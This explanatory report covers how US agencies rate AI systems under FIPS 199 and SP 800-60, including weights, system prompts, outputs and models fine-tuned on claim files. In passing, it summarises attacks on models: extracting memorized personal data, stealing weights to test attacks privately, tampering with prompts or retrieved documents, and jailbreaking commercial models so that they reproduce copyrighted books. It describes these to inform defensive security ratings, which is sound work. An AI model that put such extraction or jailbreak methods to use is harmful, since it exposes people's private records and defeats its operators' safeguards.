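# Security categorization of AI systems under FIPS 199 and SP 800-60

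## How US agencies categorize their systems

US federal agencies use security categorization to rate how much harm would follow if something went wrong with their information or computer systems. An agency gives each system a separate rating of low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those ratings decide which list of security measures the agency starts from. A payroll database, a public website and a chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits all go through the same procedure.

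Agencies' obligation to categorize their systems comes from the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress passed as part of the E-Government Act. FISMA required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to produce a standard for categorizing information and systems, guidelines on which types of information belong in each category, and minimum security requirements for each category. NIST published the standard in 2004 as FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. The guidelines became SP 800-60, a catalogue of information types with suggested ratings, which NIST based on an October 2007 reference model from the White House budget office. NIST published the minimum requirements in 2006 as FIPS 200.

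Agencies cannot protect everything equally well, so they categorize their systems to decide what comes first. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004), a bulletin for agency staff, describes the purpose as setting priorities among systems and then applying protection in proportion. A common scale also lets the budget office and Congress compare reports from different agencies.

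Agencies must apply FIPS 199 to unclassified federal information and to every federal system except national security systems, which have their own rules. A system that a contractor runs for an agency also counts as a federal system. Agencies cannot apply for a waiver because FISMA does not provide for one.

### Three objectives, three levels

NIST took the three security objectives from the text of FISMA and attached a kind of loss to each:

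- **Confidentiality** means keeping to the authorized limits on who may see information, including private and proprietary information. An agency loses it when someone discloses information without authorization.
- **Integrity** means guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction. It also covers authenticity and non-repudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent a message). An agency loses it when someone modifies or destroys information without authorization.
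- **Availability** means timely and reliable access to information. An agency loses it when something disrupts access to the information or the system, or their use.

On a plain reading, the word "unauthorized" excludes honest design mistakes. If a program computes a wrong answer because of such a mistake, nobody has disclosed, modified or disrupted anything, so under that reading the agency has not lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Categorization therefore does not measure ordinary unreliability, which is still a real problem.

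The impact levels grade how bad a loss would be:

| Level | Adverse effect | The agency's work | Assets and money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
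| High | Severe or catastrophic | The agency cannot perform one or more primary functions | Major damage or loss | Severe or catastrophic harm, involving deaths or life-threatening injuries |

Any one of these effects is enough to reach a level. NIST put no dollar figures on "minor", "significant" or "major", and left agencies to judge them in the context of their own organization and the national interest. The same sum could be minor for the Department of Defense and major for a small commission. Death is the one fairly clear threshold. Because high is the top level, a loss that could kill one person gets the same rating as a loss that could kill ten thousand.

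The 2004 FIPS 199 definitions mention harm to the organization's operations, its assets, and individuals. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which lists the controls, also includes harm to other organizations and the nation. An agency that reads the FIPS 199 definitions narrowly could give too little weight to harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

NIST writes the result, the security category (SC), like this:

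SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

An agency first rates the potential impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability for each type of information, such as medical or financial records. In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement body rates its extremely sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. For information that is already public, the agency may rate confidentiality "not applicable". It can't use that value for integrity or availability, or for any objective when rating a whole system. Every system is rated at least low on all three objectives because it has some inner workings that need protection.

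### The power plant

To get from information types to a system, the agency applies the high-water mark. For each objective, the system takes the highest rating found among the types of information on it:

system rating = max(rating of type 1, rating of type 2, …)

NIST illustrates categorization with a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds real-time sensor data and routine administrative information. The plant's managers judge that disclosing the sensor readings would do no harm, but that false or missing readings could be disastrous. For the administrative information, they judge the potential impact to be low for a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

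| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Control system, by the high-water mark | Low | High | High |
| Control system, final category | **Moderate** | High | High |

Each rating in the third row is the highest of the ratings above it, so the managers could add fifty more low-impact information types to the system and its integrity rating would still be high.

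The last row reflects the managers' judgment. They raise confidentiality from low to moderate because an intruder might learn how the control system works, which neither information type covers. The high-water mark is therefore a minimum, and people who know the system can assign a higher level.

The plant now has three ratings, but it needs a single list of controls. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, applies the high-water mark a second time, across the objectives. A system is low-impact if all its ratings are low, moderate-impact if the highest is moderate, and high-impact, like the power plant, if any is high.

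This second step is blunt because it requires strong confidentiality protections even for a plant whose readings are not secret. NIST justifies it by saying that the objectives depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually affects the others. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality and can then alter the records or shut the system down.

### From the category to the controls

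FIPS 200 sets short, general minimum requirements in 17 areas, including access control, incident response and personnel security. To meet them, agencies use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has an identifier, such as AC-6 for least privilege, the principle that users and programs get no more access than their tasks need. Many controls also have enhancements, which are optional additions with a number in brackets.

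Nobody applies the whole catalogue. The impact level selects one of three baselines, which NIST lists in SP 800-53B. By the count in cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally of controls and enhancements together, the baselines have these sizes:

| Baseline | All controls and enhancements | Access control | Supply chain risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 11 | 11 |
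| Moderate | 287 | 39 | 12 |
| High | 370 | 46 | 14 |

The biggest jump is from low to moderate, which adds 138 items, against 83 for the step from moderate to high. The growth is also very uneven. Access control more than quadruples between the low and high baselines, while supply chain risk management, which deals with the trustworthiness of what an agency buys, gains three items. A higher category therefore buys a lot of extra protection against some problems and very little against others. (A separate privacy baseline of 96 items does not depend on the impact level.)

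The access control tables in NIST's baselines document show how a system's rating affects which controls are selected. Least privilege (AC-6) is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. AC-2(12), which has an agency monitor accounts for atypical use, is only in the high baseline. AC-4(9), human review of information flows, is in none of them, so an agency that wants it must add it whatever the system's rating.

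In August 2025 NIST added a handful of controls and enhancements to the SP 800-53 catalogue but made no changes to the baselines, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, so the additions are not in any baseline.

NIST also assumed that agencies using the baselines would have general-purpose, networked systems with many users. The baselines do not address insider threats, advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time), or information that requires special protection under a law or policy. Where any of these is present, NIST expects the agency to need more controls. At least one probably applies to every large federal agency, so even the high baseline is usually incomplete.

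Agencies tailor the controls to each system. They can add controls, substitute equivalent ones, set details the controls leave open, such as how often a review takes place, and drop controls that do not fit. To drop a control, the agency must record its reasons in the system's security plan and have responsible officials approve them.

Agencies can also use the three separate ratings to downgrade some controls. If a control supports only one objective, an agency may use the version in a lower baseline that matches its rating for that objective, provided a risk assessment supports the change and the change does not weaken protection of security-relevant information. The power plant could do this with controls that serve confidentiality alone, since its confidentiality rating is only moderate. NIST's list of controls that serve integrity alone includes SI-7, on detecting unauthorized changes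 to software and information, and SI-10, on checking the validity of inputs. An agency that underrates integrity can therefore end up with weaker versions of both, or without them, even on a high-impact system.

An overlay is a published solution to a tailoring problem that many organizations share. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes it as a set of controls, enhancements and supporting information, which can be derived from a baseline or developed independently of one. An overlay can address a particular technology, and NIST has taken this approach for AI.

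All of this sits inside a longer cycle, the Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps:

1. **Prepare:** the agency sets out its priorities, responsibilities and assumptions about risk.
2. **Categorize:** it rates the information and the system under FIPS 199.
3. **Select:** it picks a baseline and tailors it.
4. **Implement:** it puts the controls in place.
5. **Assess:** it checks whether they work.
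6. **Authorize:** a senior official accepts the remaining risk and lets the system operate, or refuses.
7. **Monitor:** the agency keeps watching the system and its controls as things change.

An error in step 2 affects every later step. Assessors in step 5 check the controls that the agency selected, so they can easily miss one that it should have selected but didn't.

### Who names the information, and what the rating leaves out

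Two features of FIPS 199 decide a good deal about how it copes with technology that its writers had not seen.

A footnote in FIPS 199 defines an information type as a specific category of information "defined by an organization" or, in some instances, by a law, executive order, directive, policy or regulation. An agency whose information does not fit the existing catalogue can therefore define a new type and rate it on the three security objectives, without waiting for NIST to revise a document from 2004. This flexibility undercuts the common scale Congress wanted, because two agencies with identical systems may define different types and arrive at different categories, and an agency that never thinks to define a new type breaks no obvious rule.

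Agencies rate the consequence of a loss, not its likelihood or how an attacker might cause it. Route Fifty's *Feds finalize standards for rating security risk* (2004) reported that the May 2003 draft of FIPS 199 had three levels of *risk*. NIST received 32 sets of comments, most of them about risk assessment and threats, and the final version had three levels of *impact* instead.

Because the new rating ignores the method of attack, it doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new one. If false sensor readings could kill people, integrity is rated high whether an attacker bribes a technician, steals a password or uses a technique unknown in 2004. But an agency can't tell from the rating which of these attacks to defend against. NIST meant agencies to combine the category with information on threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk. Agencies apply that information when they tailor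 the baseline, which is itself determined by the category alone. An agency that skips tailoring therefore chooses its controls without considering how someone might attack its particular system.

### What there is to rate in an AI system

AI systems get no exemption from any of this. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, repeats a 2023 executive order's definition of an AI model as a *component* of an information system, and agencies already have to categorize their information systems. (Since September 29, 2026, under the order reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their non-statutory documents.)

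The difficulty lies in listing what the system contains. For a typical system built around a language model, the inventory looks something like this:

| Part | What it is | One way to suffer a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records from which developers built or adjusted the model | An outsider obtains personal records |
| Weights | The learned numbers that, together with the model's code, determine its outputs | Someone copies the file, or alters it |
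| System prompt | Standing instructions from the operator, which precede each user's request | An intruder rewrites the instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Files that the system looks up and adds to the model's input | Someone plants a false document |
| User prompts | Whatever people type in or upload | Details of a case leak |
| Outputs | The answers, scores or actions that the model produces | Someone changes a score before an official reads it |
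| Logs | Stored records of prompts, outputs and system activity | An intruder deletes the evidence |
| Tool permissions | The list of what the model may do in other systems, such as sending email or changing a database | Someone quietly widens the list |

Most of these are clearly information, and the method applies to them easily. Logs that contain copies of prompts need a rating that reflects what people put in the prompts. One sensitive collection of retrieved documents raises the whole system's rating, as the sensor data did at the power plant.

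System prompts and tool permissions control how a system behaves and contain little information for the public or the agency. FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect "system information", such as network routing tables, password files and cryptographic keys, to the same degree as the most sensitive user information on the system. NIST wrote that list long before system prompts existed, but the analogy is close, and an agency that accepts it cannot justify rating prompts and permissions low-impact on a system full of sensitive records.

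The running model fits less well. In another footnote, NIST accepts that programs in operation need protection and could have categories of their own, then sets the matter aside "in the interest of simplification". This assumes that the information types already capture the worst case, which is reasonable for payroll software because it can do roughly as much damage as bad payroll data. But a model with permission to act in other systems might do damage out of proportion to the sensitivity of any file it reads, and the category will reflect that damage only if the agency counts it under outputs or tool permissions.

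Whether the method works for a given AI system comes down to two questions:

1. Does the category rise when the possible harm is large?
2. Does the control baseline that the category selects contain the controls that would matter?

A system can get the appropriate baseline and still lack a control it needs. Because false readings at a power plant could be disastrous, its system is rated high impact for integrity and gets the high baseline. But suppose the managers are most worried about a single rogue operator issuing a dangerous command. The natural remedy is AC-3(2), dual authorization, which requires two people to approve the action. This control is in the SP 800-53 catalogue but not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so the managers would get it only if they thought to add it themselves.

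## Which federal information type covers a model

Suppose an agency has built a chatbot that answers veterans' questions about their benefits. Its developers trained the model only on public documents, and the weights sit on an agency server as one large file. An analyst has to choose an information type for that file. A model trained on sensitive records raises a further problem, because it may inherit their rating.

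The first volume of SP 800-60 explains how to categorize a system. Agencies list every type of information that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. They then look up a provisional rating for each type, adjust it to the circumstances and apply the high-water mark. A language model system stores weights and a system prompt, takes in user prompts and puts out answers, so a careful analyst would list all four and look for them in the catalogue.

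### A catalogue of government work

NIST organized the catalogue by what the government does, following the Business Reference Model, in which the White House budget office sorts federal work into lines of business. The 2007 version has 39 lines. NIST lists 100 information types under the 26 lines that cover the services agencies exist to provide, and 77 under the 13 that cover support and administration. Typical names are Air Transportation, Debt Collection and Travel, and none of the 177 types mentions AI, models or weights.

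This arrangement suits records that belong to one activity. A payroll file goes under Compensation Management whether it is a spreadsheet or a database. But an agency can use the same weights file to answer questions about benefits and to summarize grant applications. The file is also part data and part program, since its numbers do what code does in other software. So the analyst can classify it by the work it supports, as benefits information, or by the work that produced it, as software development. SP 800-60 allows either classification, and the two have different ratings.

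Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, the second volume of SP 800-60, supply the provisional ratings and the reasons for them. An analyst might plausibly reach for any of these entries:

| Entry | What it covers | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Development | Designing and building software in-house | Low | Moderate | Low |
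| System Maintenance | Upkeep of software built in-house | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Lifecycle/Change Management | Managing changes to systems and other resources | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Information Security | Security policies, procedures and controls | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Research and Development | Analyzing data and developing new products and methods | Low | Moderate | Low |
| IT Infrastructure Maintenance | Running networks and servers, including access rules and settings | Low | Low | Low |
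| General Information | Whatever the rest of the catalogue misses | Low | Low | Low |

None of these entries is rated above low for confidentiality or above moderate for integrity, so weights filed under them cannot raise a system to high unless someone overrides the provisional rating. Stine and colleagues expect agencies to override it when the facts warrant. They describe the ratings as only a first step and warn auditors not to use them as a definitive checklist. The reasons behind each rating therefore matter more than the rating itself, and some of those reasons are wrong for a model.

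### Finding a place for the weights

System Development is the natural first choice of information type for a model that an agency built itself. Stine and colleagues rate its confidentiality low because development information is usually not very sensitive and is released to users anyway. This reasoning does not hold for a hosted model, whose users never receive the weights. Veterans using a chatbot, for example, get only its answers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the agency's filters or logs, and can try thousands of attacks on the private copy before using one on the real system. The reasoning about integrity fits a model better because it bases the rating on the most sensitive and critical information on the system and allows anything from low to high.

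System Maintenance has the same flaw on confidentiality, but its integrity rationale fits weights well. Stine and colleagues think unauthorized changes can be particularly serious because people may struggle to identify exactly what changed. Changes to weights are even harder to identify than changes to source code, which a programmer can read. An analyst could use this to argue for a high integrity rating, although the provisional rating is moderate. Both entries describe software built in-house, so as worded, neither covers a model that the agency bought or downloaded.

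Under Lifecycle/Change Management, an agency may raise confidentiality to moderate if disclosure would help an adversary compromise the system, or if the information is a trade secret. Either condition could apply to a model's weights. But this information type concerns the management of changes, so it fits the model much less well than it fits the record of who retrained the model and when.

Research and Development comes closest on confidentiality. The analyst has to consider how far disclosure could help hostile institutions harm US interests. If the research involves security measures or law enforcement tools, adversaries might learn how to counter them, which justifies a high rating in extreme cases. The starting rating is still low, partly because universities do much of this research with the agencies and intend to publish it. The integrity rationale fits poorly because it deals with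 disrupted research and lost funding, while the harm from altering the benefits chatbot is that veterans get wrong answers. The model is also hard to classify as research once the agency puts it into service.

### Finding a place for prompts and outputs

A system prompt is a kind of configuration setting and a list of tool permissions is a kind of access rule, so both fit the IT Infrastructure Maintenance information type. Stine and colleagues write that this type's confidentiality impact equals that of the most sensitive information on the system, yet they recommend low. They also recommend low for integrity, because people rarely need the information urgently or act on it at once. But a chatbot applies its system prompt to every request, so a malicious edit takes effect immediately. An analyst who copies the table would rate every security objective low, whereas following the FIPS 199 rule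 on system information means protecting prompts and permissions to the level of the most sensitive user information, which could be two levels higher.

The Information Security type is an alternative for system prompts that mainly list what the model must refuse. Its low confidentiality rating is defensible for these prompts, because users often coax chatbots into revealing their instructions and an agency shouldn't rely on keeping them secret. Its moderate integrity rating also makes more sense than the low rating for infrastructure.

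User prompts need no AI-specific information type. A veteran who types in a Social Security number has supplied Personal Identity and Authentication information, and one who gives the date of a disabling injury has supplied Entitlement Event information. Both types are moderate on all three objectives. The difficulty for the agency is predicting what people will type. An analyst who rates a help line's chat window by its purpose rather than its contents, and so chooses Customer Services, will underrate it, because that type is low on all three objectives.

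Outputs are harder to categorize because the harm depends on who uses them. NIST's general advice on integrity says the worst effects usually come when someone acts on altered information or sends it to other organizations or the public. If the chatbot's answers count as Advising and Consulting, integrity is low, since Stine and colleagues expect altered advice to have "at most, a limited adverse effect". That seems optimistic for a busy public service, because an altered model repeats its bad advice to everyone who asks. Knowledge Dissemination also starts at low, but rises to moderate if the agency spreads erroneous or defamatory material. If a claims officer relies on the same answer to decide a claim, Entitlement Event information fits better, and its integrity rating starts at moderate.

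### One file, three baselines

The information type chosen for the weights barely matters for the benefits chatbot, because the user prompts already make the system moderate on all three security objectives and no provisional rating in the table is higher. The weights affect the system's category only when they are the most sensitive information on it, as in a repository that stores only models.

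Take a repository that holds the weights of a model for spotting benefit fraud. Three analysts could come to three different results:

| How the analyst classifies the weights | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact level | Controls and enhancements in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Information, provisional rating kept | Low | Low | Low | Low | 149 |
| System Development, provisional rating kept | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | 287 |
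| Research and Development, with confidentiality raised because fraudsters could study the model | High | Moderate | Low | High | 370 |

The first analyst, who chose General Information, has the weakest case. Stine and colleagues want agencies to assess that type in the context of their mission, and catching fraud is a serious mission. But this option takes the least work, because the catch-all type comes with low ratings already filled in.

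The second analyst gets a moderate baseline for the wrong reason, because the rating comes from integrity and confidentiality is still low. The agency may therefore be able to downgrade the controls that serve only confidentiality. Yet theft of the weights is arguably the most serious loss here, because a fraudster with a private copy could test claims against it until one passed.

The third analyst's result depends on calling this case "extreme", which a reviewer could easily dispute. So the category can rise with the harm, but only if an analyst sees the harm independently and argues for a rating higher than the provisional low.

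### The revision that NIST began in 2024

NIST has started to replace the 2008 guide. On January 31, 2024 it released an initial working draft of Revision 2, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), much of it still in outline. The draft has four steps:

1. Identify the information types.
2. Determine the impact level of each type.
3. Assign the system's security category.
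4. Document the process.

Under the 2008 process, agencies looked up ratings in one step and adjusted them in another. The draft combines these steps and makes documentation a separate one. In step 1, agencies only identify the information types that are input into the system, stored, processed or output. This instruction is almost identical to the 2008 wording, so it would cover weights and prompts no better or worse than before. In step 2, an agency can assign its own preliminary level when no provisional one applies, which still allows for unlisted types. Step 3 is more promising for AI because NIST plans to include guidance on "critical system functionality", which could cover harm from a model's actions as well as harm from losing its files. However, the draft contains only the heading for this guidance.

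The draft's proposed taxonomy draws only on version 3.1 of the Business Reference Model, from May 2013, and the registry of controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. NIST deliberately left out provisional ratings at this stage, so an analyst who found a type in the new taxonomy that covered a model's weights would still have no provisional rating for it.

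The newer Business Reference Model still sorts by activity. The Department of Justice's *FEA BRMv3 Service Mappings and Agency IT Portfolio Summary Part Mapping*, a guide for the department's own staff, assigns each IT investment to the business or mission area it directly supports. Financial systems go under Accounting, grants systems under Federal Funds to States and Local Governments, and general hardware and software under Provide and Maintain IT Infrastructure. By that logic, a fraud model would go under criminal investigation and a general-purpose chatbot under infrastructure, even if both used the same weights. The guide also retires two intelligence services and moves their investments to ten more specific ones, so the budget office can subdivide a field when it sees a reason to.

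The CUI registry has more to offer an analyst. The National Archives, which maintains it, lists no category for AI, models or weights, but several existing ones could apply:

- Controlled Technical Information, which the registry groups under defense
- Export Controlled, and Export Controlled Research
- General Proprietary Business Information
- Information Systems Vulnerability Information

If weights fall into any of these categories, the CUI program guidance that NIST quotes in the draft requires a confidentiality rating of at least moderate, one level above every entry in the 2008 table. A vendor's model might well count as proprietary business information. The benefits chatbot, which agency staff trained on public documents, probably wouldn't fall into any category, because no law requires the agency to protect it. The minimum applies only to confidentiality, so it doesn't raise the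 integrity rating of a model whose main risk is tampering.

A dedicated AI category would go against a recent effort to reduce the number of categories in the CUI registry. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that runs the CUI program, described that effort in an undated blog post and said it was starting with the privacy categories.

The comment period for Revision 2 closed on March 18, 2024, and NIST planned to publish a full public draft afterward. In early December 2026, NIST's page for the document still showed only the January 2024 version, so agencies still use the 2008 catalogue.

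### Proposals for an AI information type

Neither NIST nor the National Archives has proposed an information type for models, weights, prompts or outputs in its published material on the SP 800-60 catalogue and the CUI registry. When NIST announced Revision 2 of SP 800-60, it listed its aims as better treatment of privacy, alignment with the current Risk Management Framework and consistency with the CUI registry, and did not mention AI.

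NIST's draft SP 1800-39, *Data Classification Practices*, which was open for comment until March 30, 2026, demonstrates how organizations can use commercial tools to find and label sensitive data in emails, file repositories and data lakes. The announcement lists secure AI model training among the things that good labels make possible. Those labels would apply to the training data, and the announcement doesn't suggest any for the trained model.

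Individual agencies may have defined their own information types. SP 800-60 has them record these types in their own documentation, which an analyst at another agency is unlikely to see.

### Whether NIST should add a shared entry

The case against a shared entry starts with the fact that agencies can already define their own information types, using the rating criteria in SP 800-60. NIST also warns that overly broad categories would make its rating advice too general to use, while covering every element of information at every agency would make the guide unwieldy and require constant changes. The current catalogue is 18 years old, so an entry tied to today's file formats could be obsolete for most of the time it is in use. On this view, a catalogue of government functions should leave formats out, because the harm from a corrupted fraud model comes from the fraud decisions, not from its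 storage as weights.

The point about harm is right, but the catalogue has never sorted information as strictly by function as the argument implies. SP 800-60 includes four types for privacy information that do not come from the Business Reference Model, among them the Personal Identity and Authentication type that covers the veterans' prompts. Its entry for IT infrastructure lists password files and switch settings. The CUI registry, the second source for the new taxonomy, includes presentence reports, patent applications and national security letters, which are kinds of document. NIST has made exceptions when a kind of information was important and did not fit well in the functional scheme.

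Supporters of a shared entry can point to what happened before the CUI program. According to the National Archives, whose account NIST reproduces in the draft, each agency developed its own practices for sensitive unclassified information. Agencies labeled similar information differently and sometimes gave different information the same label. The government then set up the program to standardize practice across more than 100 departments and agencies. That history concerns document labels, but inconsistent model ratings would also result from many offices deciding separately without a common reference.

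Even so, identical files should not always get the same rating. NIST's draft gives the example of three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. One lists newsletter subscribers, another people who have filed for retirement benefits, and the third undercover law enforcement officers. A single rating for all contact lists would not make sense, nor would a single rating for all model weights, whether they belong to a museum's visitor guide or a fraud detector.

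A shared entry could avoid this by giving a rule instead of a level. The 2008 catalogue already does so in places. For Program Evaluation information, Stine and colleagues tell agencies to match the ratings of the program they are evaluating. NIST could write an entry for "model development and operation", an activity that would fit beside System Development. Agencies would rate confidentiality by what a thief could do with a working copy of the model or an extract from it, integrity by the most consequential decision that relies on its outputs, and availability by the service that stops when the model does. Agencies would still reach different ratings, but because they had answered the same questions, a reviewer could see where they disagreed.

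Any agency could adopt such an entry for itself today. That would not help analysts at other agencies who have never thought of weights as information, and who will find General Information at the end of the list, rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

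## A model fine-tuned on sensitive agency records

Suppose the benefits agency also wants a model that drafts decision letters for its claims officers. Its staff download an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can copy. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of text, in this case 40,000 closed claim files. The files contain names, addresses, injuries and dates of birth, and the agency rates them moderate for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst now has to rate the new weights, which look like just a long list of numbers.

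### How a claim file gets into the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During fine-tuning, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each correct token:

loss = −log p(correct token | preceding text)

Suppose one file contains the sentence "Maria Lopez, who injured her back in 2019, lives in Dayton." The model learns general patterns from thousands of files, such as a city coming after "lives in", but no general pattern links Maria Lopez to Dayton. The training software usually goes through each file several times, and it can reduce the loss on "Dayton" much further only by making that word more likely after her name in particular, which researchers call memorization.

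An attacker recovers the detail by giving the model the words that come before it (the prefix) and reading the continuation. An attacker who can also see the token probabilities can score many candidate cities and keep the most likely ones.

Letter drafting is risky because the letters themselves contain names and addresses. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) explain in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that standard fine-tuning calculates the loss only on the responses the model should learn to write. Personal details in a response therefore affect the weights directly, while details that appear only in the input affect them indirectly.

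### What researchers have recovered

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce its training text word for word. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the early experiments recovered hundreds of passages, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found more memorization in larger models and of text that appeared more often in training. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) shows that these attacks can be very simple. It describes a test in which GPT-J, a public model, was prompted 5,000 times with an empty email header. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data.

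The best evidence on how unevenly models memorize comes from books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny because it is the product of 50 token probabilities. Even if every token had a 90% chance, the product would be only about 0.5%. The paper counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%.

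Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly sampled passages, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the model's training. No passage came close to the memorization threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

Safeguards on commercial models do not reliably stop extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while the other two needed a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get around the safeguards. Most of the researchers' attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

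A famous novel is a poor substitute for a claim file because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. Furukawa and Oprea's experiment was much closer to the agency's situation. They took real medical questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people with invented personal details, and added exchanges that used those details, such as one about editing an email to a doctor. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 7B, a fairly small open-weight model, on this data. Then they tried to recover each person's details in 50 guesses, from both the fine-tuned model and the base model, which had not been trained on the invented details.

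| What the attacker has | Detail sought | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Name and the record with personal details removed | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Name and the record with personal details removed | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Name and the record with personal details removed | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

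The base model succeeded by guessing, which is easy when an email address follows from a name. Fine-tuning added the difference between the last two columns. That gain is real but modest, and an attacker with 50 candidates still has to work out which one is right. Dates of birth hardly leaked. Furukawa and Oprea did not try to recover Social Security numbers, which are probably at least as hard to extract because nobody can guess one from a name. Model size made a big difference. With five guesses and a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning added 4.8 percentage points to email recovery for the 7B model and 13.8 for a 14B one.

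Real records gave a weaker result. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports to write follow-up plans, a task that does not require patients' names. Given the text just before a name, the base and fine-tuned models each completed one name correctly. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Under a looser test that accepted any name in the reports, fine-tuning raised the number of different names from 719 to 1,334, though many of those could be common German names.

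For the letter-drafting model, then, a thief would probably recover some people's details and fail with most.

### The inheritance rule

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has proposed a rule for such weights in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). If an agency runs a model on its own machines and sensitive information passes through without changing the model, that exposure cannot cause the model to leak the information later. If the model changes, the agency must assume that the information is now part of the model and treat the model as sensitive. Fine-tuning on the claim files changed the weights, so the weights get the same confidentiality rating as the files, whether or not anyone has extracted a record.

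This also affects the computers used for development. Software teams usually build in a lightly protected test environment and move the finished product into a better protected one. If the agency fine-tunes on real claims in the test environment, it puts moderate-rated weights on a server that may have only low-rated protection. An agency that adopts this rule has to apply it in the Categorize step of the Risk Management Framework, because that is when it rates the weights, although Kressel and colleagues write that their guidance leaves that step largely unaffected.

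The CUI rules support the same conclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets a minimum of moderate confidentiality for ordinary CUI, known as CUI Basic. The Government Contractor (2024), a legal periodical, notes that the legal definition of CUI covers protected information that the government "creates or possesses". If the claim files meet that definition and someone can recover protected details from the weights, which the agency created, it is hard to see how the weights could fall outside it. The argument is weaker for weights that hold only faint statistical traces of the files.

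For the letter-drafting model, the floor and the inherited rating are both moderate, so the floor matters only if an analyst argues for a low rating. The *Safeguarding* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows an agency to rate CUI Basic above moderate only internally or by agreement. If the agency sends the weights to another agency, the recipient can treat them as moderate unless the two have agreed otherwise.

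In its Notice 2026-01, on using CUI with AI, ISOO (the Information Security Oversight Office) defines a "closed AI system" as one whose behavior does not change after deployment unless developers or administrators modify it. The letter-drafting model fits this definition. The label could mislead analysts, but it is no reason to lower the rating of the model's weights, because they still contain whatever they absorbed from the claim files before deployment.

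### Three files and one system

Agencies often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of changes. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + AB

where *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a thickness of 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Staff can save *A* and *B* as a separate adapter file, or add them into the base model to produce a full set of fine-tuned weights. The agency ends up with three files:

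| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Fine-tuned weights | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Adapter file | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Officers' prompts and the draft letters | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

The base model may well contain personal data, as GPT-J did. The inheritance rule, applied literally, would make the model sensitive. But anyone can download the same file, so losing the agency's copy discloses nothing new.

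The adapter and the fine-tuned weights need the same confidentiality rating because they expose the same information about the claimants. The base model is public, so a thief could add the adapter to the base model to get the fine-tuned weights, or subtract the base model from the fine-tuned weights to get the changes. The adapter is easy to underrate because it is small and useless on its own.

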